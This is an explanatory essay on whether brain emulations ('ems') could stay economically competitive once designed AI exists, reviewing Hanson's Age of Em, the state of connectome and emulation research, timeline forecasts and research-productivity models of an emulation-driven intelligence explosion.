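# Whether brain emulations could stay competitive once designed AI exists

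## Brain emulations, designed AI and what it means to compete

A brain emulation, also called an upload, is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. Nobody has built one. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has studied since 1994 what would happen to the economy if such programs became cheap, and he concludes that they would take over almost all paid work from humans. They would also have to compete with artificial intelligence that engineers build without copying anybody's brain. The few people who have studied this competition disagree sharply about whether emulations could still earn a living once that kind of AI can do the same work, and for how long.

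### What an emulation needs

Hanson likes to explain brain emulation by comparing it to running old software. Suppose a useful program runs only on an obsolete computer. A programmer could watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that behaves the same way. Or the programmer could write an emulator, which imitates the old computer on a new one, and run the original program unchanged. Hanson says in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with John Horgan, that the second route requires no understanding of how the old program works. In this analogy, a person's memories, skills and habits are the program, and the brain's cells are the old computer. Engineers would have to know how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, but not how billions of such cells together produce a legal argument or a joke.

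According to Hanson, brain emulation requires brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, models of how every kind of brain cell processes signals, and cheap computers.

Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image them, and trace each cell from section to section. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses (the junctions between neurons) at about one cubic millimetre, and reports that reviewers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger. The standard imaging method, electron microscopy, also records little about the molecules that set the strength of each synapse, which is why Hanson's condition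 mentions chemistry.

The cell models may be harder still. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo drafted with help from an AI model, calls finding the rules by which neurons respond and change "functionalization". The biophysics of how a neuron responds over milliseconds is well established, but how its connections change over hours and days, which is how a brain learns, is much less well understood. The memo calls this the critical uncertainty. An emulation that lacked the rules for these changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could form no new memories, and errors in the rules could leave it in something like a permanently drugged state. In *Chace on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson grants that imperfect emulations will come first and says that they would be far less useful in most jobs.

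Computers have come closest to what is needed. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the speed of the links between chips have replaced raw processing power as the main hardware limits on simulations the size of a mammal's brain.

The same report distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causal processes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The diary contains too little information to determine the brain of the person who wrote it, so the model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well, but it will probably make up an answer if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it has none.

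### Designed AI

Designed AI, in contrast, is AI that people engineer or train without copying an individual brain. Writers on emulation often call it "de novo AI". Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, described the aim as "designing intelligent systems from scratch", and *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes it as developing intelligent algorithms by hand. Both descriptions are now slightly dated, since developers train large language models on data and write few of their rules directly. These models still count as designed AI because their architecture is not the brain's, even though they learn from human writing. *Building Brains on a Computer*, from Asimov Press, compares them to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of flapping wings.

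Engineers might distil an emulation, which means recording what it does and training a smaller, cheaper network to imitate it. The LessWrong memo counts the result as a kind of emulation, but under the stricter test of Zanichelli and colleagues, a network that had learned only from the emulation's outward behaviour would be a simulation, with the same weakness as the diary model. This distinction can matter a good deal, because a distilled copy might be affordable where the full emulation is not.

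### The economy of *The Age of Em*

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) takes cheap brain emulations, which Hanson calls "ems", as given and applies standard results from economics and other fields to predict the world they would create.

Almost all the economic effects of brain emulation would come from copying. A firm that needs a thousand programmers would find one excellent programmer and run a thousand copies. Hanson's 1994 article illustrates the effect on pay with an emulated contract lawyer who is offered the chance to have herself copied. The copy would have to borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. If wages for contract lawyers are comfortably above what the copy needs to get by, the loan is worth taking, and the lawyer agrees. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Every copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down, and the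 copying stops only when the wage reaches the lowest level she will accept. This would happen even if most lawyers refused to be copied, because a handful of willing ones could fill the market, and a large share of all contract lawyers could end up being copies of one woman.

In the book, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and utilities an em runs on by the time 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. He calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that wages sink to subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Talented ems would earn no premium, because copying makes the most skilled em as plentiful as any other, according to a passage of the book reproduced by Econlib, an economics website.

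In the book's scenario, selection is intense, and most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original human. In interviews, Hanson has spoken of a few hundred people. A typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, works most of its waking hours, and lives in virtual reality in one of a few very dense cities. Many are "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire when their task is done. Biological humans lose their jobs quickly. Hanson explains why in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Paula Klein, 2016): ems are such close substitutes for people that if they are much better at any job, they are probably better at nearly all of them. Humans live on their investments and, as a group, grow rich.

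Their investments would do well because the economy would grow at an unprecedented rate. World output now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson expects it to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines, whereas raising a human worker takes about two decades. He thinks the speed at which ems think would contribute little. He bases his estimate partly on how long today's factories need to produce machinery equivalent to their own, which is roughly one to three months according to a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He also draws on past growth. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson notes that the economy of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years and that of farmers about every thousand, and he projects a similar jump from the industrial rate. Three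 eras are weak evidence for a trend. The factory estimate seems better supported, though it assumes that em hardware would be no harder to reproduce than ordinary machinery.

None of this shows that emulations will come before other kinds of advanced AI. Hanson says as much in *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to the review. He claims expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge social change, but treats the likelihood of that change as an auxiliary topic on which he claims less. Readers sometimes mistake the scenario's detail for evidence of its premise.

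### Competing, existing and living on savings

From here on, an emulation (em) counts as competitive if it can earn at least the cost of its hardware and energy by selling its work in an open market. This standard is demanding in Hanson's economy, because copying has already pushed wages close to running costs. A human professional whose work falls in price can take a large pay cut and still afford food. An em earns at most about four times its running cost, so it has far less room for a cut. If designed AI drives the price of a task below that running cost, ems must stop doing the task.

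Whether emulations are competitive also depends on what they compete against. Hanson dates the start of the em era to when emulations become cheaper than humans for most jobs. But where designed AI can do a job equally well, no buyer will pay an emulation more than the AI costs, so an emulation might be cheaper than every human and still find no work.

Emulations could exist without being competitive. Zanichelli and colleagues list reasons for building them that are unrelated to wages: neuroscientists want to see how perception and memory arise from circuits, and clinicians want a quick way to test treatments. Research grants could keep a laboratory's emulation running for decades even if it never held a job.

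An emulation also doesn't need a wage to survive. Alexander's review uses invented prices to show how an em could retire. Suppose that renting the computing power to run an em at normal speed costs $100 a year, and that the em has saved $10. If the cost falls in proportion to speed, as Hanson thinks it would over a very wide range, then running at a thousandth of normal speed costs 10 cents a year. A bond paying 1% on the $10 would cover that indefinitely, though the em would experience only about one week every twenty years. A society might therefore contain a great many emulations long after they had all stopped earning, provided that it stayed stable and respected their property.

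Emulations could also be competitive without bringing about an emulation era, a period in which they do a large share of the world's paid work. Surviving in a few niches would make them competitive but would fall well short of an era. What counts as a large share is partly a matter of choice. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson offers to bet that ems will collect more than X% of world income at some point within the first D economic doublings after they become as cheap as the median human worker, leaving both X and D open. He adds that his book would remain pretty relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income. A critic who expected designed AI to earn the other 90% could accept that forecast and still call the period an age of designed AI.

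### Which comes first

Much of the disagreement depends on which technology arrives first. Hanson's 1994 article considers the case where, as its title states, uploads come first. He reasoned that computers might match the brain's power well before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence, and that modelling small parts of the brain might prove easier than designing a mind. His 2016 book considers the same case, with designed AI less than halfway to human abilities when emulations appear. If emulations do come first, there is little reason to doubt that they would find work initially. The open questions are how long their lead would last, and whether millions of fast, gifted emulated engineers would end it early by building better AI themselves.

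If designed AI comes first, emulations would face a market that already has a cheap supplier, and the dispute is over whether they could enter it at all. Present forecasts mostly favour this order. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away, while the LessWrong memo forecasts human-level AI within 20 years and probably within ten. Hanson thinks emulations could survive arriving late. He argues that human brains now compete with computers while running on old biological hardware that barely improves, and that emulation would remove this handicap, so emulations would take back many of the tasks that humans had recently lost. The memo's counterargument is that purpose-built AI would do almost any cognitive task better and more cheaply than a human mind in any form.

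The two could also arrive close together, most plausibly if advanced AI did the remaining research on emulation. Even then, the memo allows for a gap of about a year, or six months if everything went right at the first attempt. A gap that short could still matter, because AI has been improving fast and the memo considers it unlikely to stall at just that point. The argument therefore shifts from arrival dates to rates of improvement and the cost of running each kind of mind.

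Hanson would object to describing designed AI as "arriving". He expects it to accumulate over a long period as many separate tools, each taking over some tasks, and he calls the idea that one team will suddenly invent a general AI "pretty crazy". He is partly right. By the memo's estimate, a current language model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, so designed AI can already do some paid tasks, and whether it or emulations come first may differ between occupations. But his objection helps the case for emulations only if a sizeable set of tasks remains for them when they arrive.

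Views on this question fall into three camps. The LessWrong memo argues that emulations will probably come after human-level AI and are unlikely ever to compete with it. Anna Salamon gave a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She describes emulation as "not a stable resting point" but a possible help in building safe AI, which suggests that emulations would flourish briefly before something else took over. Hanson thinks emulations may stay competitive at many tasks for a long time while designed AI gradually gains on them.

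He measures "long" against an economy that doubles every few weeks, and the whole em era may last only a year or two of calendar time. He has never claimed that it would be permanent, and he told Horgan that the economy would eventually change again into "something new, I know not what". All three camps therefore expect that emulations will eventually stop doing most of the work. They disagree about when this will happen, what will cause it, and whether the successors will be designed machines, heavily altered descendants of emulated people, or something that nobody has yet described.

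## The case that emulations would arrive too late

The simplest reason to doubt that emulations would ever earn much is that they would come too late. If designed AI already does most paid work by the time the first usable emulation runs, there may be few jobs left. The strongest version of this argument holds under several forecasts. At the present pace of neuroscience, a human emulation is decades away, and human-level AI probably isn't. If human-level AI comes first and speeds up brain research, the remaining laboratory work would still take most of a year or longer, while AI kept improving. If AI research stalled, engineers might still learn from brain research how to build strong AI before anyone had emulated a person.

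### Where the research stands

Neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but they still cannot emulate the worm. The LessWrong memo calls BAAIWorm the most advanced model of a whole animal in 2026. BAAIWorm reproduces the worm's basic movements, but it cannot learn because its synapses never change, and it does not represent any individual worm.

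Critics often cite the worm as evidence that wiring diagrams do not lead to working emulations. Max Schons, the physician who led the project behind the 2025 report on brain emulation, replies in his essay for Asimov Press that researchers lack complete recordings of the worm's neurons. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in worms that cannot move and less than a third in worms that can. Moving worms are harder to record because a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second, and no current algorithm can follow its body through all the shapes it makes.

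Larger brains have the same problem as the worm's. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once precisely enough to see each neuron fire. In mice the record is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. They call raising this to 100 million a key challenge for the next decade, and they expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Researchers who want to emulate a mammal will therefore have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

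Mapping has advanced much faster. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and about $100 million could be enough. He credits a technique that swells brain tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, a Google AI tool that cuts human proofreading about eightyfold.

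The fruit fly is the largest adult animal with a finished brain map. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of the male's brain and central nervous system in September 2026. It has more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026). A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece of one that anyone has densely reconstructed is one cubic millimetre. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

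Work on whole human brains is cruder still. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120th of normal speed, for about five minutes of brain time. The team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell. Stanford plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data collected over five years, but *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Even if it worked, a model that only learned to predict brain activity would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

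### The fruit fly "upload" of March 2026

In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems appeared to be far ahead of all this. Its chief executive wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly," and the company released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats, next to a display of flickering neurons.

The brain model in the demonstration, which a Berkeley group published in 2024, contains about 140,000 neurons. Each one adds up its incoming signals, fires when the total passes a threshold, and resets. As Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) explains, the fly map supplied only the wiring and the number of contacts between cells. A separate program guessed from images which chemical each synapse uses, and every neuron has the same threshold and timing because nobody can measure these for each cell. The model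 is still informative. When the Berkeley group switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The group also tested the model's predictions on live flies, and some held up but others failed.

Eon connected this model to an existing virtual fly body. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the two exchange information every 15 milliseconds. For example, dust on the antennae activates the matching sensory neurons, the brain model runs, and a few of its output neurons make the body walk, turn, groom or feed. Separate controllers trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. A critical essay, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, points out that about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that job in a living fly, and that Eon simulated none of them. The essay adds that a short script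 (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes a similar criticism, that a body that can already walk will turn even a badly wrong signal into a step. Researchers at the University of Washington tested this in *The digital sphinx*. They used a model based on a worm's wiring to control a virtual fly body, trained networks to link the two, and got the fly to walk, although worms have no legs. The peer reviewers welcomed the warning but criticised its rigour. The researchers had not tried a random or scrambled network in place of the worm's, and since worms also move rhythmically, the worm's wiring may have contributed to the walking. The experiment still shows that getting a virtual body to walk is weak evidence that the brain model controlling it is faithful.

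Eon claims far less in its technical account than in its posts. It describes the visual activity in the video as somewhat "decorative", says the team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and lists learning and hormonal changes among the things largely missing. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, says he told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment.

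One commenter on the critical essay defended Eon's approach, arguing that brains evolved to work in noisy conditions, so a crude model of a large brain might still behave properly. Another replied that brains may tolerate random errors but cope badly with an error that affects the whole system, citing LSD, which changes a person's thinking in minute doses. The first commenter answered that such errors would show up in small samples of neurons, where researchers could correct them early. That may be true, but nobody has shown it for learning over days or weeks, which a job requires.

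### Schons's dates and their error bars

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young zebrafish's, within three to eight years, given roughly $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says costs could easily be ten times higher. He says the mouse emulation could also come ten years later, and the human one 20 to 50 years later, between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

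Even the central estimate depends on large savings that nobody has yet achieved. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons scales up current costs and estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion. His budget for the whole emulation is lower, so it seems to assume that mapping will become much cheaper over the next two decades.

The first human emulation might also be a poor worker. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first models would be generic and lack any particular person's memories. The economy Hanson describes depends on copying an unusually good lawyer or programmer, and a generic brain would not provide one. The LessWrong memo also says Schons forecasts a model whose synapses stay fixed. This seems slightly unfair, since he lists changes in wiring among the things a viable emulation must include. But the memo is right that fixed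 synapses would be a severe handicap at work.

More money could bring these dates forward, but according to the memo, emulation is unlikely to attract anything like AI's funding before human-level AI exists. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and the memo estimates its funding at the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI.

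### What would remain for a superintelligent AI to do

The memo roughly estimates how long it would take to develop an emulation if AI far more capable than people arrived first and took over the research. Its author says the ideas are their own, but they used Anthropic's model Claude extensively for the calculations and writing, and Claude wrote most of the appendices with the detailed cost figures.

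The memo assumes that such an AI would quickly finish all the work that is only thinking or computing, such as tracing neurons through images and designing experiments, but that the biological work would remain. The AI would first have to complete functionalization, the task of finding the rules by which neurons respond and change. Laboratories would grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a known way, chemically fix them after a set time, and examine their molecules. The examination destroys the neuron, so each one provides a single measurement. A batch takes one to three months to mature. This stage would take three to six months if one batch is enough to derive the rules and a second to check them, or six to twelve months if it needs three or four batches.

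Nobody knows how many measurements the rules would require. By the memo's figures, a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The AI could instead simulate synapses molecule by molecule, but with current methods that would cost at least a thousand times as much per measurement. According to the memo, better algorithms will probably narrow this gap, but its approach still includes at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

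In the next stage, the AI would scan at least one mouse brain, run the emulation and compare the emulation's behaviour with a real mouse's. The memo allows two to four months for this, enough for one or two attempts. The human scan would then take another two to four months, including several weeks of chemical preparation that more equipment could not shorten.

These stages mostly have to happen one after another. Without the rules, the AI could not run the mouse scan and so could not test it. Because scanning destroys the brain, a team that scanned a person before the mouse work had succeeded might discover that it had failed to record some crucial protein and could not scan that brain again. A cautious team might also want to try monkeys, according to the memo.

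The stages add up to seven to twenty months. The memo's best case of six months also requires simulations to replace most of the experiments, and its author considers more than a year realistic.

The schedule also depends on manufacturing many microscopes. The memo estimates that a human scan needs 16,000 microscope-years, so finishing in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes. The world currently makes a few hundred comparable instruments a year. Even the 16,000 figure depends on engineers combining the sharpness of one existing method with the speed of another. The sharp method alone would need about 900,000 microscope-years. Under the memo's schedule, factories would build the microscopes during the earlier stages. This is possible in a world with very capable AI and plenty of robots, but it is probably the most optimistic part of the schedule.

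The memo's author doubts that a superintelligent AI could find a completely different way to read a brain, because the information is spread through about 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue in details some 15 nanometres across, and no known method can extract that much from a living brain, but admits to not having tried very hard to rule out alternatives. Schons expects AI to speed up parts of the work enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another and on handling tissue. He was writing about AI progress in general, not about superintelligence. If his doubts also apply to superintelligence, the gap between human-level AI and the first emulation would be much longer than a year, which would strengthen the case that emulations would come too late.

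Starting early would help little. By the memo's guess, ten years of work by the whole field before human-level AI would shorten the later schedule by about two months. The memo argues that functionalization, the stage that delays the rest, needs AI close to human level, and that more capable AI would soon supersede most of what people had worked out beforehand. A halt to AI development would help more by giving emulations time to catch up. The memo's guesses are a 10% chance that the world agrees to a halt and a 10% chance that emulations then prove useful, which multiply to about 1%.

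### What emulation research would teach AI designers

The argument so far assumes that human-level AI is coming soon, but a second argument is meant to work even if it isn't. To emulate a brain, researchers have to learn how neurons process signals and how experience changes the connections between them. These rules are not specific to one person, so engineers who knew them could build a network from brain-like parts and train it from scratch, without scanning anybody. Bostrom calls such systems neuromorphic AI, and he warned in *Superintelligence* that a push towards emulation might produce them instead.

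Researchers would know the rules before the first human emulation ran, which supports this worry. On the memo's schedule, the gap is four to eight months. On Schons's dates it is more like ten years, because a convincing mouse emulation would already need most of the same knowledge. AI companies would have strong reasons to use that knowledge as soon as anyone published it.

One reply draws on Hanson's comparison with old software. Programmers can write an emulator without learning how to write the programs that run on it. Similarly, researchers could understand every type of synapse and still not know which starting arrangement of billions of neurons grows into a mind that can learn law. This objection is reasonable but weakens as brain maps improve, because engineers would learn a good deal about that arrangement from detailed maps of mouse and human brains.

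So far there is little evidence for a large spillover. A complete map of the adult fly brain has existed since 2024, and it hasn't obviously improved anyone's AI. Programmers connected the male fly map to video games within days of its release, and Leong describes one of these systems steering Mario into walls. AI currently seems to help neuroscience more than neuroscience helps AI, with tools like PATHFINDER speeding up neuroscience research. The memo, which otherwise favours the view that emulations will be late, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day. The spillover argument therefore matters mainly if today's AI methods stop improving, and in that case it is plausible but untested.

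### Hanson's opposite forecast

Hanson long expected emulations to come first, partly because of what AI researchers told him. He asked those he met with at least twenty years of experience how far their own specialty had moved towards human-level ability in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the distance. At that rate a specialty would take 200 to 400 years to reach human level, so he concluded that human-level AI was probably centuries away by the usual methods. He thought emulation might take about one century, which left plenty of time for an age of emulations before designed AI.

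The survey was informal, and its question was hard to answer well because researchers in a field like computer vision have no scale for measuring 5% of the way to human ability. The calculation also assumes that progress stays steady and that each specialty advances separately. Since the survey, large neural networks trained on general data have improved performance in many specialties at once.

Recent progress is hard to reconcile with Hanson's rate. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model of theirs had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Two months earlier, Google had released PATHFINDER, which automated most of a job that had taken skilled people 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron. By 2026 Claude could draft most of the technical appendices to the LessWrong memo, though its figures need checking.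 These examples make a wait of several centuries look very unlikely, and Hanson's expectation that emulations would come first depended heavily on that wait. They don't prove that human-level AI is close in every occupation, because models can do well on tests and still fail at long or unusual jobs.

### Whether coming second would matter

The evidence that emulations will arrive after designed AI is fairly strong, but they might still find work. If an emulation could do a task more cheaply than designed AI, or enough better to justify a higher price, it would get the job whenever it arrived. Hanson's claim that emulations would take back jobs from computers relies on this possibility.

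Late arrival would keep emulations from ever being competitive only if designed AI were better value at almost every task by then. A long delay makes this more likely, since AI would have had more years to improve and firms would have organised their work around it. But a delay could also help emulations, which are expensive to run, because computers would probably be cheaper by then. AI might also have helped researchers find the rules for learning and memory, so that the first emulations put up for hire could remember their employer's instructions from one day to the next.

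## The case that emulations would soon build their own replacements

If emulations came before designed AI, firms that wanted designed AI could make many copies of the best emulated researchers and run them much faster than humans think. Decades of remaining research might then take months, and the emulations would lose their jobs to the AI they had designed.

Salamon argues that if human researchers can design a general AI, simulated humans can design it faster. She thinks a world with emulations either ends up with designed AI or somehow stops the research permanently. In her talk, she gives the example of a country that reaches emulation four years before its rivals and runs its emulated scientists at 1,000 times human speed, which would give it 4,000 years of thinking. She mentions this because it would leave time for careful safety work, but it might also be enough time to finish the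 AI.

### How copied engineers would speed up research

Carl Shulman, Salamon's collaborator on the talk, had described the mechanism in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a 2008 blog post. He imagines a company whose few thousand engineers have just brought the cost of running an emulation below a skilled professional's wages. The company can scan its own engineers and run copies of them for less than new staff would cost. The copies already know the project, and the company can run one at high speed until it learns a neighbouring field, then duplicate it. Skilled people are no longer scarce, and computing hardware becomes the main limit on further research.

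Shulman thinks the company could get a lot of hardware. A government might take over the technology under national security laws and give the project a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies at human speed. If the government left the company alone, its emulations could make music, games and books to sell online, and the profits would pay for more computers.

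He describes what happens next with a small model. Let *s* be the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving the emulation software, *h* the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

because *h* × *e* is the number of researchers at work. Past research makes emulations cheaper to run, so *e* depends on *s*. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, the stock of research doubles at regular intervals. If *e* rises faster than that, the doublings come closer and closer together, and if it rises more slowly, each doubling takes longer than the last.

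Shulman says a tenfold increase in hardware could turn steady growth into an immediate explosion. In the equation, though, ten times the hardware only makes the same events happen ten times as fast. Whether growth accelerates depends on how *e* responds to research, and the post includes no measurements of that. The model also counts one year of work by a million copies as a million years of work by one researcher, which Hanson disputes.

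The post is about better emulation software, not designed AI. But the same workforce of emulations could switch to building designed AI, and each improvement in the emulation software would make that workforce larger.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book, he also thinks a "second transition" from emulations to designed AI may follow the first. He expects it to be less explosive than a direct jump from human society to AI, because emulations would already be numerous and fast. That might make the new AI easier to control. A less explosive transition would still do little to support emulations' wages, which in Hanson's economy are already close to running costs.

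In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander mentions superintelligent AI as one of the things that might end Hanson's short era, but he doesn't argue that it would come sooner than Hanson expects. He mainly objects to Hanson's comparison of a rapid "intelligence explosion" to a comic book plot, because he thinks a handover from humans to ems within a year or two is just as strange. Hanson was mocking the idea of a single secret project that takes over the world. The self-replacement argument doesn't require such a project, because ordinary competing firms could employ the copied researchers. In a comment under the review, Daniel Kokotajlo accepts an era of about two years but calls Hanson's scenario "very incomplete", because designed superintelligence would come next and decide what happened to everyone.

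### Hanson's reply

Hanson has answered an extreme version of the argument. In it, the world has had about 1,000 AI researchers of average quality, and emulation supplies a million who are each 100 times as good and run a million times as fast. Research would then go 100 billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

Hanson thinks almost every step of this is wrong. Running an emulation a million times as fast costs at least a million times as much, so the team would use the resources of a trillion emulations at human speed. An economy that could spare them would already have grown enormously. He also doubts the hundredfold difference in quality. Some researchers publish far more than others, but copies of them assigned to different problems might not have done so well. He says that most useful innovation comes from outside formal research, and that where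 economists have measured how progress varies with the number of researchers, progress grows more like the square root of that number, so four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. He adds that countries spending more on research don't grow much faster, although this is weak evidence because countries use one another's discoveries.

Hanson's main reply is that the rest of the economy would speed up too. Firms could put copied researchers to work on batteries or building methods as easily as on AI. If all innovation accelerates about equally, designed AI arrives sooner in calendar time but after the same amount of economic growth. Hanson assumes that designed AI would need about three centuries at past rates, or 20 economic doublings of 15 years each. If emulations arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain. In an economy that doubles every month, these take only ten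 months, but output grows about a thousandfold, which he considers a whole era. He also expects emulations to live through many centuries of subjective time before anyone builds designed AI.

Hanson then adjusts the figure of ten doublings. Researchers could inspect and experiment on emulated brains, which might help AI more than other fields. He doubts that this would even double AI's relative pace, because programmers learn little from reading someone else's tangled code, so at least five doublings would remain. But perhaps half of an em economy's growth would come from making more ems and machines rather than from innovation, which would stretch ten doublings to twenty.

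The weakest part of this reply is the assumption that AI research would speed up only a little more than other innovation. Much AI research happens inside computers, whereas people have to make and test new drugs and building materials in the physical world. Hanson answers that physical processes strongly limit only a modest share of fields, and that other fields can partly compensate by spending more. If he is wrong, and AI research speeds up ten times as much as innovation in general, only one of his ten doublings remains.

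It is also hard to establish that the economy would double every month. A post on Econlib (2016) objects that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which Hanson lacks. Slower growth wouldn't necessarily mean fewer doublings before designed AI arrived, since on Hanson's reasoning AI research would slow down too. It would mean fewer if firms could expand AI research much faster than the economy grew.

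### What a millionfold increase in effort would achieve

Suppose that designed AI needs another 100 years of work at today's level of effort, and that emulation raises effort a millionfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an equation that economists use for this kind of question:

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level that technology has reached, and α is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. It is below one if they duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the easier discoveries run out.

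For a fixed goal, only λ matters, because the 100 years already include the growing difficulty of the work. A millionfold increase in effort therefore speeds up progress by a factor of a million to the power λ. The table shows the results for several values of λ. The third column assumes that effort jumps a millionfold on the first day, and the last column assumes that it starts at today's level and doubles every month, along with Hanson's economy.

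| Power (λ) | Speed-up from a millionfold jump | Time needed after the jump | Time needed if effort doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 53 minutes | 10 months |
| 0.75 | about 32,000 | 28 hours | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 5 weeks | 17 months |
| 0.4 | about 250 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 0.25 | about 32 | 3 years | 31 months |
| 0.14 | about 7 | 14 years | 4 years |

The result depends very strongly on the power if effort jumps suddenly, but much less if it grows gradually, because building up the workforce then takes most of the time. Since the economy doubles every month, the last column also gives the number of economic doublings, which is 10 to 21 for powers of 0.4 and above. That is close to Hanson's range, even though the calculation ignores his claim about other fields. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether effort would jump suddenly or grow gradually.

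A full millionfold jump would be difficult. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes roughly 50,000 AI researchers paid about $100,000 each. A million times as many would be 50 billion, who at the same pay would cost $5 quadrillion a year, roughly forty times current world output. If each emulation cost only $100 a year to run, as in Alexander's invented example, the total would be $5 trillion a year, which the world could afford if it were determined to. A sudden jump therefore requires emulations to be extremely cheap from the start and enough computers to be already available to run them.

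### Which power the evidence supports

Economists have not settled on a value for λ. The number of researchers grew while discoveries became harder to make, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in their productivity comes from duplicated work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate of 3.1 for β in the whole economy from 1930 to 2015, but this assumes that λ is 1. If λ were 0.75, β would be lower, and the data alone do not show which pair of values is right. Published estimates varied so much that the size of the duplication effect was hard to judge, so Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled them in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*.

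The figure closest to AI research comes from Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of its development. *GATE* uses those records to set a value of about 0.4 for human labour, not far from the 0.5 of Hanson's square root. It lowers this to 0.14 for money, assuming that a 1% increase in spending adds only about 0.35% to research labour. Emulation should remove most of that reduction, since a firm could copy a good researcher whenever it had the hardware. The 0.4 figure is therefore the better guide, though improving a chess program may be quite different from designing a general AI.

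Hanson's book offers weaker support for diminishing returns. Scott Alexander points out on Slate Star Codex that it relies on a 2011 paper about government research funding and crop productivity, and that private research often has larger effects. Alexander was discussing how soon AI would arrive without emulations, but his criticism applies here too. He goes too far when he paraphrases Hanson as claiming that the amount of research doesn't affect progress. Even if progress grew only as the 0.25 power of research effort, the added research would still fit a century of progress into three years.

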